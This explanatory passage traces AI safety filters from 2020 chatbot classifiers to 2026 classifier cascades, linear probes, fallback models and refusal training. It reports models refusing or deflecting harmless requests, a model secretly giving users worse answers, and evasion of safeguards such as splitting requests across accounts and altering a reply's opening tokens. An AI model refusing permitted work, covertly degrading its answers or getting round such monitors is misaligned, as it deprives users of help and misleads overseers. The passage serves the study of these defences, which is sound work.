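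They replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as it appears, together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in about 226,000 queries, roughly half the rate for the older design, where they found 13 in 695,000. With so few discoveries, though, chance would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about a quarter of the time if both designs were equally easy to break. Successful attacks also took longer. Four jailbreaks of the older design got at least half-detailed answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, while the only one to do this against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

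In 2020, context had added only 2.5 points of F1. It probably matters more in frontier safety, because an insult is often offensive by itself, while somebody who wants help with a weapon can first agree on a code with the model. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair, since a larger model now had to monitor every answer.

### A cheap first check

Most conversations are plainly harmless, and a small model can recognise many of them. Cunningham and colleagues next arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, and only the larger one could refuse. A false alarm at the first step used some extra computing but didn't affect the user, so the team could set the first threshold low.

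The cascade needed less than a fifth of the computing of the single exchange classifier, although much of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software. The small classifier still had to read every exchange and accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computing. The cascade had about the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities as the single exchange classifier, with five in 569,000 queries. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, which was an intermediate version.

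The team then looked for a first step that would cost almost nothing. When a language model writes, it already computes a large set of internal numbers, its activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text:

p(harmful | text up to token t) = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, and W is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant, b. The total, called a logit, can be any number, and the function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50%, 3 gives about 95% and −3 about 5%. Training sets only W and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

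Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all of these activations needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

### Teaching a probe when to worry

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later includes a question about a weapon, ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other. This pushes the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm on harmless text.

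The team made two changes. During training they averaged the logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't set off an alarm. They also gave more weight to the errors at the points where the probe was most suspicious:

weight at token t = exp(z̄ₜ) ÷ the sum of exp(z̄) over all tokens

where z̄ₜ is the averaged logit. A point with a logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −3. In a harmful conversation, the probe can therefore treat the innocent opening as innocent at almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, a confident alarm anywhere is costly, as it should be when a single alarm ends the answer.

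The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges from people attacking the system. It outperformed the cascade's small classifier and nearly matched the large one. But it more often flagged harmless scientific requests, which legitimate users most need a CBRN filter to let through.

Because the labels don't mark where the harm is, a probe can also learn shortcuts, such as technical words that often appear in harmful exchanges, without detecting the harm itself. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) argues that earlier classifiers, including Anthropic's, were designed mainly for accuracy and speed and didn't address this problem. Markov and colleagues had earlier seen a simple form of it when their classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because so many of its hateful examples were tweets.

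Probes have become one of several standard tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists them in a report on safeguards its members use or study, along with trained classifiers and general language models instructed to act as classifiers. The Forum says developers usually have to retrain a probe for each new version of a model because the activations change. It also warns that people can get past instructed classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Any system that judges one conversation at a time, even an accurate one, would seem to share this weakness.

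### The combined system

The probe and the separate classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so Cunningham and colleagues combined them. In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds the two logits in fixed proportions:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

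If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, equivalent to a probability of about 77%. A high score from either one can therefore outweigh a mildly negative score from the other.

The team compared four designs.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
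| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final design had the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability found in an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming. It took 30 hours to find, and no attack got even half-detailed answers to all eight questions.

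The reduction in computing is much clearer. The final design uses less than a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needs. Anthropic's own summary, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the design adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals in 5,000 conversations with a different model and different rules. The 0.05% was measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, in a trial that ran alongside normal service. The team's own version of the older design refused 0.073% in real use, and compared with that, refusals fell by about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

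### What the reference lists show

In both the 2020 and 2026 systems, a classifier scores the user's message and the model's reply in context, and the system sends the reply only if the score is low enough. But Sharma et al. and Cunningham et al. don't cite Dinan et al. or Xu et al.

Sharma and colleagues cite Markov and colleagues on data quality, active learning and artificial examples, and Inan and colleagues for another classifier of this kind. Both of those teams cite Dinan and colleagues, which makes an indirect link. Markov and colleagues do so when discussing red teaming, so their citation is weak evidence about where the screening came from. Inan and colleagues' citation is more relevant because it concerns the need to check a chatbot's replies.

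Anthropic may have got the idea from Facebook through this chain of citations, but its team could also have thought of it independently. Checking what goes into a system and what comes out is an obvious precaution, and Xu and colleagues were already calling a separate classifier "a classic way" to make a chatbot safe in 2020. The Constitutional Classifiers resemble the two-stage model, but it is unproven that they derive from it. The linear probes are even less connected to the dialogue papers, since Cunningham and colleagues trace them to research on the inner workings of neural networks.

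### Ten attempts in a million exchanges

Even with a refusal rate as low as 0.05%, whether most alarms are right depends on how rare real attempts are. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, and ten of them (an invented figure) are real attempts to get help with a weapon. Suppose also that every classifier catches all ten, which is generous, and that each published refusal rate is the share of all exchanges that raise an alarm.

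| System | Refusal rate | Alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, attacked in the first bounty | 44% | 440,000 | 439,990 | 1 in 44,000 |
| Improved 2025 version, CBRN rules | 1.74% | 17,400 | 17,390 | 1 in 1,740 |
| Improved 2025 version, chemical-weapons rules | 0.38% | 3,800 | 3,790 | 1 in 380 |
| Older design, measured again for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 730 | 720 | 1 in 73 |
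| Final 2026 design | 0.05% | 500 | 490 | 1 in 50 |

Even with the final design, 98% of the alarms are false. This figure assumes that the classifier catches all ten real attempts, but if it caught only five, the number of false alarms would rise only from 490 to 495. The assumed number of attempts matters much more. At the 0.017% rate that Markov and colleagues found, hateful threats would occur 170 times in a million exchanges. If a classifier caught all of them and raised 500 alarms in total, about a third of the alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right with only ten real attempts, the system could raise only ten false alarms in a million exchanges, about a fiftieth as many as the final design raises.

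The example also shows why it helps to start with a check that takes little compute. The probe would send about 55,000 of the million exchanges to the second step, nearly all of them harmless. Refusing all of these would make the service very irritating to use, but the second step clears about 54,500 of them without users noticing.

The remaining false alarms don't fall evenly across topics. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. If 1% of exchanges concerned chemistry or biology and all the false alarms fell there, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that about 5% of those exchanges were refused. A working chemist could then run into several refusals a day.

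Anthropic accepted a high rate of such errors when it released Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected its classifiers to block many legitimate questions about biology and send them to a less capable model. It knew this would frustrate biologists but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and the classifiers allowed it to release the model to everyone else.

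## What the user gets when a filter fires

A biologist whose question set off Claude Fable 5's classifiers in June 2026 still got an answer, but from a weaker model. When a user set off BlenderBot's classifier in 2020, the bot might invite them to talk about Cheetos. How many false alarms users will tolerate depends a good deal on what they get instead, which affects how broad a filter a company can use.

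### An apology or a change of subject

Xu and colleagues tried two canned responses. The bland one began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for talking. The other was a non sequitur that ended "How about we talk about X?", with X picked at random from 1,087 topics classed as safe. In one test conversation, a person said they made fun of old people and called them gross. The unfiltered BlenderBot agreed, while the filtered version suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan.

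The team had people chat with each version of the bot. Crowdworkers then read two conversations, one with the version under test and one with the unfiltered bot, and picked the speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. The version with the bland reply lost 40 to 60, which was statistically significant. The version that changed the subject lost 46 to 54, which could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues thought this made sense because a new topic can at least start a conversation, and they had the bot change the subject in the rest of their experiments.

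This is weaker evidence than it looks. Both versions had learned their canned response in training, but on one set of ordinary conversations, the bland version used its response 1.2% of the time and the version that changed the subject used its response 0.2% of the time. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of how often people saw it. In the chats that the crowdworkers compared, the second version changed the subject in 0.0% of its replies, to one decimal place, so they can hardly have been objecting to that.

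### Replies to abusive users

Earlier researchers had mostly studied canned responses as a way to handle abuse. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that one in ten conversations with a chatbot may include unprovoked abuse from the user, and they summarise three studies of how a bot should reply. Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser (2019) compared replies to sexual harassment, including jokes, polite refusals, evasion and playing along, and found that the reply people considered most appropriate depended on the type of offence. Another group compared evasive, apologetic and hostile replies, and people enjoyed the apologetic bot more and responded to it less negatively. A third group measured whether users offended again, and found that changing the subject and addressing the user by name worked better than confronting users, sympathising with them or asking why they had said it.

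These findings are hard to combine because each group built its replies differently and measured something different. The groups all assumed that the right words can change how the user behaves. That seems reasonable for someone who is swearing at a chatbot out of boredom. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon is after information, so the tone of a refusal will make little difference to them. The wording still matters to harmless users whom the filter stops by mistake.

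Meta used a safety classifier and a canned reply when it put BlenderBot 3 online for American adults in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about 26% qualified. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's replies in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in the others. They also found that the bot ignored the user's last message in 7.6% of its replies to adversarial users and 5.8% of its replies to everyone else. The canned reply was designed to change the subject, so it may explain part of the difference.

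In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end abusive conversations in its consumer apps. The company intended this as a last resort for when a user persists after several attempts to redirect the conversation, and told the models not to do it when somebody might be in danger. The user can't send more messages in that conversation but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and try again, so the feature offers little protection against a determined attacker. Anthropic's main reason for adding it was to protect the models' welfare, in case they have any. The toxicity-era replies were meant to benefit the user or the company, and they resemble this feature mainly in that the bot declines to continue.

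### Filters for whole subjects

BlenderBot's topic filter detected politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships, rather than offensiveness. When Xu and colleagues had people discuss these subjects, the ordinary safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of the examples. The topic classifier did well on politics and religion, with an F1 of about 88 on each, and less well on medical advice, with 76. It found only 32% of the examples about sex and relationships, perhaps because crowdworkers talk about dating differently from people on the Reddit forums it was trained on.

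Filtering by subject made the bot safer under attack. On the adversarial test, the topic filter alone raised the share of acceptable replies from 55% with no filter to 73.3%. Adding it to the classifier trained on BAD raised the share from 94.4% to 96.6%. But the topic filter interrupted ordinary conversation about three times as often as the safety classifier, on 8% of replies compared with 2.6%. If interruptions are independent, more than half of chats with ten replies would include at least one interruption from the topic filter, compared with fewer than a quarter for the safety classifier.

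These versions sent a non sequitur whenever a classifier fired, so they are a better test of how people feel about a change of subject.

| Filter added to BlenderBot | Replies that changed the subject in ordinary chat | Preference, filtered to unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on BAD | 0.3% | 47 to 53 |
| Better safety classifier | 2.6% | 45 to 55 |
| Classifier trained on BAD, and topic filter | 4.8% | 51 to 49 |
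| 2019 safety classifier | 4.9% | 55 to 45 |
| Better safety classifier and topic filter | 8.0% | 50 to 50 |
| Topic filter alone | 8.0% | 37 to 63 |

Only the last result is statistically significant. Xu and colleagues suggested that frequent interruptions had made the bot less engaging, so they preferred the safety classifier for practical use. But the version with both filters changed the subject just as often and tied with the unfiltered bot, and they said they didn't know why. Frequency alone can't explain both results, and someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether the loss was real.

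The obvious remedy is to detect a sensitive subject without avoiding it. OpenAI did this for biology when it released ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that carries out tasks, in July 2025. The product's system card, a document about its risks and safeguards, describes a filter with two tiers. A fast classifier detects only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model checks the reply against a list of biological threats, and the system blocks the reply if it falls into a forbidden category. A student who asks how cells divide triggers the first tier but still gets an ordinary answer.

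This screen works like the 2020 topic filter until the classifier fires. After that, as in Anthropic's cascade, the user still gets an answer if the first step raised a false alarm. This works only if the second model can tell a harmless biology question from a dangerous one, and Anthropic decided in 2026 that its classifiers couldn't yet do this well enough for its strongest public model.

### A weaker answer in place of a refusal

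Anthropic released that model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a small group of vetted organisations with some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that when a classifier blocked Fable from answering a request on certain subjects, a less capable fallback model would answer instead. At launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the subjects included cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities.

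The biology filter was at first very close to the topic filter of 2020. Anthropic says it launched Fable "with almost all biology queries blocked". The company also kept its earlier, narrower classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, all its recent frontier models have these classifiers, so somebody who asks plainly for help with such a weapon shouldn't get it from the fallback model either.

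In the consumer apps, users see a notice each time the system switches models. The blogger cozypet, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called this "close to the most humane way to enforce a limit" and reported Anthropic's view that a fallback is a far better experience than a refusal. A simple calculation shows how much better it could be. The average loss to harmless users is roughly

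loss = share of harmless requests flagged × (value of the strong model's answer − value of what the user gets instead)

Suppose the strong model's answer is worth 1 and a refusal is worth 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers refused one in 2,000 exchanges (0.05%), so the average loss per exchange was at most 0.0005. If a fallback model's answer is worth 0.8, each false alarm loses 0.2, and the filter can fire on one exchange in 400 for the same average loss. The value of 0.8 is invented, but whatever the figure, users will tolerate a broader filter if the substitute is better.

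Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If each session has 20 exchanges and each affected session has one fallback, 5% of sessions also comes to one exchange in 400. The rate per exchange could be higher, because a person who asks one question about biology will probably ask another. As with refusals, the burden is uneven, and somebody studying for a biology exam would have seen the notice constantly in June.

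A canned response could never have made such a broad filter acceptable, because each false alarm would leave the user without an answer. But a fallback requires a second model that is good enough to be useful and too weak to be dangerous, which Facebook didn't have in 2020. BlenderBot's problem was rudeness, and a smaller chatbot trained on the same Reddit threads would have been rude too. When the concern is dangerous capabilities, a weaker model is safer because it is less capable.

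The August 2026 account of the biology safeguards gives the model's abilities as the reason for the fallback and mentions no research on offensive chatbots. The fallback resembles the canned responses and topic filter of 2020, but the account doesn't show that it came from them.

### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable originally also treated requests for help with building the most advanced AI models differently. It gave these users deliberately worse answers without telling them, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

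The *System Card* explains that Anthropic was concerned about helping other developers build models as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", although it was unsure how serious this risk was. The classifiers covered a few specialised tasks, such as designing AI chips or setting up infrastructure to train very large models. Anthropic expected them not to affect most AI research.

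WinBuzzer (2026) reported that researchers objected to hidden changes because they could distort evaluations and the development of advanced models. Someone who gets poor results when testing Fable on a machine learning task needs to know whether the model is bad at the task or a filter fired. Without a notice, a filter could be the cause of any weak answer in the field. Users also can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so the developer loses one way of finding its mistakes.

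Anthropic apologised and changed the arrangement within two days. Since 11 June, these requests have gone to an Opus model and the user has been notified, as with the other restricted subjects. WinBuzzer describes the hidden safeguards as a defence against distillation, but the *System Card*'s list of changes links the reversal to AI development.

Making the safeguard visible also made it easier to probe, because an attacker learns at once which wording triggers it and can try another. WinBuzzer also mentions a risk of more false alarms while the classifiers improve. Still, secrecy did a lot of harm to honest research, given that the safeguard was aimed at competitors and Anthropic itself doubted how serious that threat was.

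### From launch to Fable 5.2

The filters soon became stricter for programmers. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

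Blocking that behaviour added little security. The blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's stronger argument for a broad filter is the "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only harmless material. Fable's margin for cybersecurity was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model.

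A wide margin is easier to justify when every request inside it still gets a decent answer. It's less clear that the margin should stay wide once the classifiers improve, and Anthropic has since narrowed it in stages.

The largest change came on 7 August. Anthropic had consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewritten the constitution for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail. It had also produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% from their level at launch. People could now ask Fable to interpret a laboratory result, explain symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. By then, the fallback model for biology was Claude Opus 5.

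The company doesn't say how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, only that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful material and dual-use research (research that could serve good or bad ends). Without that figure, the 85% reduction is hard to judge. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described it more narrowly, as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If so, a professional biologist may have noticed much less improvement than a patient with a question about a blood test.

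Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This version is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, which is similar to the work that had worried the government in June. Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Requests to write exploits (programs that attack a vulnerability) still go to an Opus model, as do requests for penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission.

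In November, Anthropic kept the division between a guarded public model and a less guarded one for vetted users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need more than it allows for security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2.

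### What researchers still lose

After the August update, the filter still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes such work as barred, although users still get an answer from Opus 5. That may make little difference to a researcher. Anthropic itself wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

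The 0.8 in the earlier calculation is plausible for a question about symptoms, which Opus 5 can presumably answer almost as well as Fable. It is far too high for research at the edge of what models can do. Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the fallback because it lacks Fable's most advanced abilities in biology, so it is the worst substitute for people like drug developers, who want those abilities and set off the filter most often.

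Protein design is one example of what users may lose when a filter fires. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Nearly half of the designs worked, across 12 targets, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. A scientist who asks Fable 5.1, which is the same model, for help with such a design gets an answer from Opus 5 instead. Anthropic doesn't give Opus 5's success rate on this task, so the size of the gap is unknown.

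The safeguards also seem to lower scores on programming tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The models differ only in their safeguards, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap, though some of it may be chance. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, Anthropic scored a task as zero whenever the safeguards intervened. On most other tests, an Opus model finished the task in those cases. An outsider who tests Fable is therefore sometimes measuring a mixture of two models, and anyone comparing it with a competitor's model needs to know how often Opus took over.

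Better classifiers can recover only part of this loss, because some harmless research looks like preparation for harm. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers know about this resemblance and can present dangerous work as ordinary research. If a vaccine laboratory and somebody pretending to work there send identical requests, a classifier has no basis for treating them differently.

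Anthropic responds by checking the person as well as the text. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists access to Mythos with safeguards intended for professional research, and a similar programme covers cybersecurity. The first scientists joined in partnership with the US government, and in September Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic had expanded both programmes by November, but researchers still have to apply and wait for approval, and those it doesn't accept get the fallback model.

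## Training the safe reply into the model

BlenderBot's changes of subject and Fable's fallback model both depend on a separate classifier that triggers them. In 2020, Xu and colleagues also tried to do without one. A separate classifier needs extra computing power and makes a model harder to share, and anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. They also thought a chatbot should eventually be able to recognise for itself when it is saying something unsafe.

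### A change of subject as the right answer

Xu and colleagues' method, baked-in safety, uses a classifier only to prepare the training data. A chatbot learns from examples that pair a conversation with the reply it should give. In one example, the message was "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the reply was "I accept that I hate you too." Ordinary filtering would have deleted this example. Xu and colleagues kept the message and replaced the reply with one that changed the subject, ending "How about we talk about Party City?", a chain of party-supply shops. They did the same wherever the classifier flagged the last message or the reply, then trained the chatbot as usual. They preferred this to deletion because a chatbot trained without abusive messages may respond badly to them, and chatbots of the time often copied the user's words.

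On the 180 adversarial conversations, 75.6% of the baked-in model's replies were acceptable, compared with 55% for BlenderBot without protection. When the same classifier was instead kept separate from the model and used to check each reply, 87.2% were acceptable. The baked-in model gave 44 bad replies, and the model with the separate classifier gave 23.

The team had added the non sequiturs to a finished chatbot. A chatbot they trained with non sequiturs from the start did worse, at 68.3%. It changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit conversations but in only 0.4% of those to polite conversations between crowdworkers. It may have learned to recognise Reddit's style more than offensiveness, which would have helped little against attacks written by crowdworkers.

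The results depended heavily on the mix of training examples. In an experiment with a smaller model, the team replaced the replies in half of the flagged Reddit examples with non sequiturs and discarded the other half. The classifier then flagged 0.05% of the model's replies to Reddit conversations, compared with 15.9% for an ordinary model. But the new model changed the subject far too often, and its score for matching human replies in polite conversation fell from 0.153 to 0.072. Fine-tuning on polite conversations fixed this but raised the share of flagged replies to 13.2%. To get the share down to 0.2% while keeping the conversation normal, the team had to add non sequiturs to the fine-tuning data too and give them extra weight.

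Xu and colleagues used baked-in safety again, under that name, when they updated BlenderBot 3 in 2023, and over-caution was again a problem. A reward model (a classifier trained on people's judgments of replies) approved 90.4% of the chatbot's replies before they baked in a single canned response and 39.7% afterwards, because the chatbot also gave that response in harmless conversations. They then varied the canned responses, made them name the sensitive subject, and penalised the chatbot during training for using them in safe conversations.

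Approval returned to 90.4%, and the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations rose from 59.8% to 99.6%. The second figure is probably too high, because the classifier that measured safety had also picked out the unsafe training examples. When the team only penalised unsafe replies, without giving the chatbot anything to say instead, it often produced incoherent messages. The team kept an outside classifier as a second safeguard.

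### Harmless by saying nothing

Anthropic ran into over-caution by another route. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers compare pairs of replies. They trained a preference model to give each reply a score that predicts which one people will choose:

p(people choose A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

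If A scores two points higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. RLHF then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores. For the harmlessness comparisons, workers red-teamed the chatbot and picked the more harmful reply at each turn, as in the study by Ganguli and colleagues.

Many early versions of the chatbot gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they would recommend therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and that it is easier to learn than being helpful because the chatbot only has to recognize which requests are harmful.

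The data made this worse because workers always continued from the more harmful reply, leaving few examples of good answers later in such conversations. The team wanted the chatbot to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. Like Facebook's team, they had to adjust the mix of training data. For the time being, they used a larger share of ordinary requests for help, which partly solved the problem.

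They cite Facebook's 2020 paper among methods for reducing harm, and they tested their preference model on the company's BAD dataset, where it gave lower scores to the chatbot replies that people had labelled harmful.

### Replies that explain the objection

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, blamed the evasive replies on crowdworkers who had rewarded them. They wanted an assistant that would still decline harmful requests but always explain why. Their constitution was a list of 16 principles for the assistant's own replies, and they used it as follows:

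1. They gave a harmful request to a model trained only to be helpful. Asked for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
2. They told the model to criticise its reply according to one of the principles.
3. They told it to rewrite the reply. The new one said that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and advised against it.
4. They repeated this for about 183,000 requests and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies.
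5. They had a model compare pairs of replies according to the principles, and used its choices in place of crowdworkers' judgments of harmlessness for the reinforcement learning.

The rewriting resembles baked-in safety because in both, developers keep the harmful message and train the model on a better reply. But the new reply fits the request instead of being canned. In a footnote citing Xu and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers concede that evasiveness "could be a virtue" in some contexts but treat it as a problem because it makes the assistant less helpful and transparent. So they knew about the canned response and deliberately moved away from it, but the footnote doesn't show that they got the idea of rewriting replies from Facebook.

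Bai and colleagues report that the new assistant was "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers found it less harmful than the earlier assistants at the same level of helpfulness. The comparison somewhat favours the new assistant, because these workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the older assistant had learned from workers without that instruction. With too much training, the new assistant also added stock phrases of its own, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to attacks.

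### Refusals that are shallow and too broad

A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so a reply that begins with an apology usually continues into a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) presents evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In its tests, making a model without safety training more likely to start with a refusal made it about as safe as a model with that training. Anything that makes the reply start differently can therefore bring out the harmful answer, and a little further fine-tuning can also undo the safeguard.

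*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes this as a known problem in current models, but it relies on the 2024 work for that, so it is weak evidence about the newest models. It proposes having the model write a short assessment and a decision before answering. In a test, this spread the effects of safety training over the whole assessment, so an attacker could no longer bypass them by changing the opening words.

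Models can also refuse harmless requests. XSTest (2023) pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench later added borderline prompts that only look unsafe. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used these and two other test sets. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, refused to help create a website for debatable content "with a focus on freedom of speech". It also refused to respond to a person who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory. OpenAI's early moderation classifier had made much the same mistake with the names of groups.

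Newer tests measure over-refusal in longer exchanges. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 340 harmless prompts with risky-sounding words, 240 unsafe prompts for comparison, and a separate set of multi-turn conversations. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tests models that look up documents before they answer. Harmful text in those documents could make a model refuse a harmless question, so rewording the question might not prevent the refusal.

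A simple count of refusals doesn't distinguish a polite partial answer from a lecture, so *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a five-step scale. It ranges from answering directly to refusing even safe related requests, scolding the user or ending the conversation.

### Reasoning about a written policy

A model trained on examples of refusals has to guess the rule behind them. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a method that teaches the rule itself, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes as training models to reason about written safety policies before they answer. It works with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, and has four steps:

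1. The developers attach the relevant policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it. They record its reasoning and its answer.
2. Another model with access to the policy throws out the unsafe answers.
3. The developers train the model on the remaining examples without the attached policy, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards it for complying or refusing correctly.

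In an example from OpenAI, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. In its reasoning, the model identifies this as shoplifting and recalls a rule against giving detailed instructions for theft. It then declines to help, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI* reported that o1, one of the first models trained this way, did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in OpenAI's tests. The tests measured how well a model rejected harmful requests and allowed acceptable ones. OpenAI has since applied the same training to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

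Developers of open models have copied the method. *STAR-1* (2025) combines the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into policies for eight kinds of harm. The researchers attached these policies to 41,000 requests and had DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, reason about each request. They needed only about 1,000 examples for the final training set.

Safety training can still make a reasoning model refuse too many harmless requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared several methods on small open models. SafeChain made models refuse fewer harmless requests but protected them poorly against harmful ones. R2D blocked most harmful requests but made models refuse many more harmless ones. The paper's own method struck a better balance, but models trained with it still refused a noticeable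 number of harmless requests.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI changed what it rewarded when it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the change with a question about the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Someone preparing a firework display or building a bomb could ask this. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave complete figures when the user phrased the question in dry technical language, but refused when the user asked "how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and then requested the same figures.

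Developers had trained o3 to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which it had to infer from wording that anyone can change. This is especially difficult in biology, where many questions have both a useful general answer and a dangerous detailed one. A rule that allows only full answers or refusals will either block students or help attackers.

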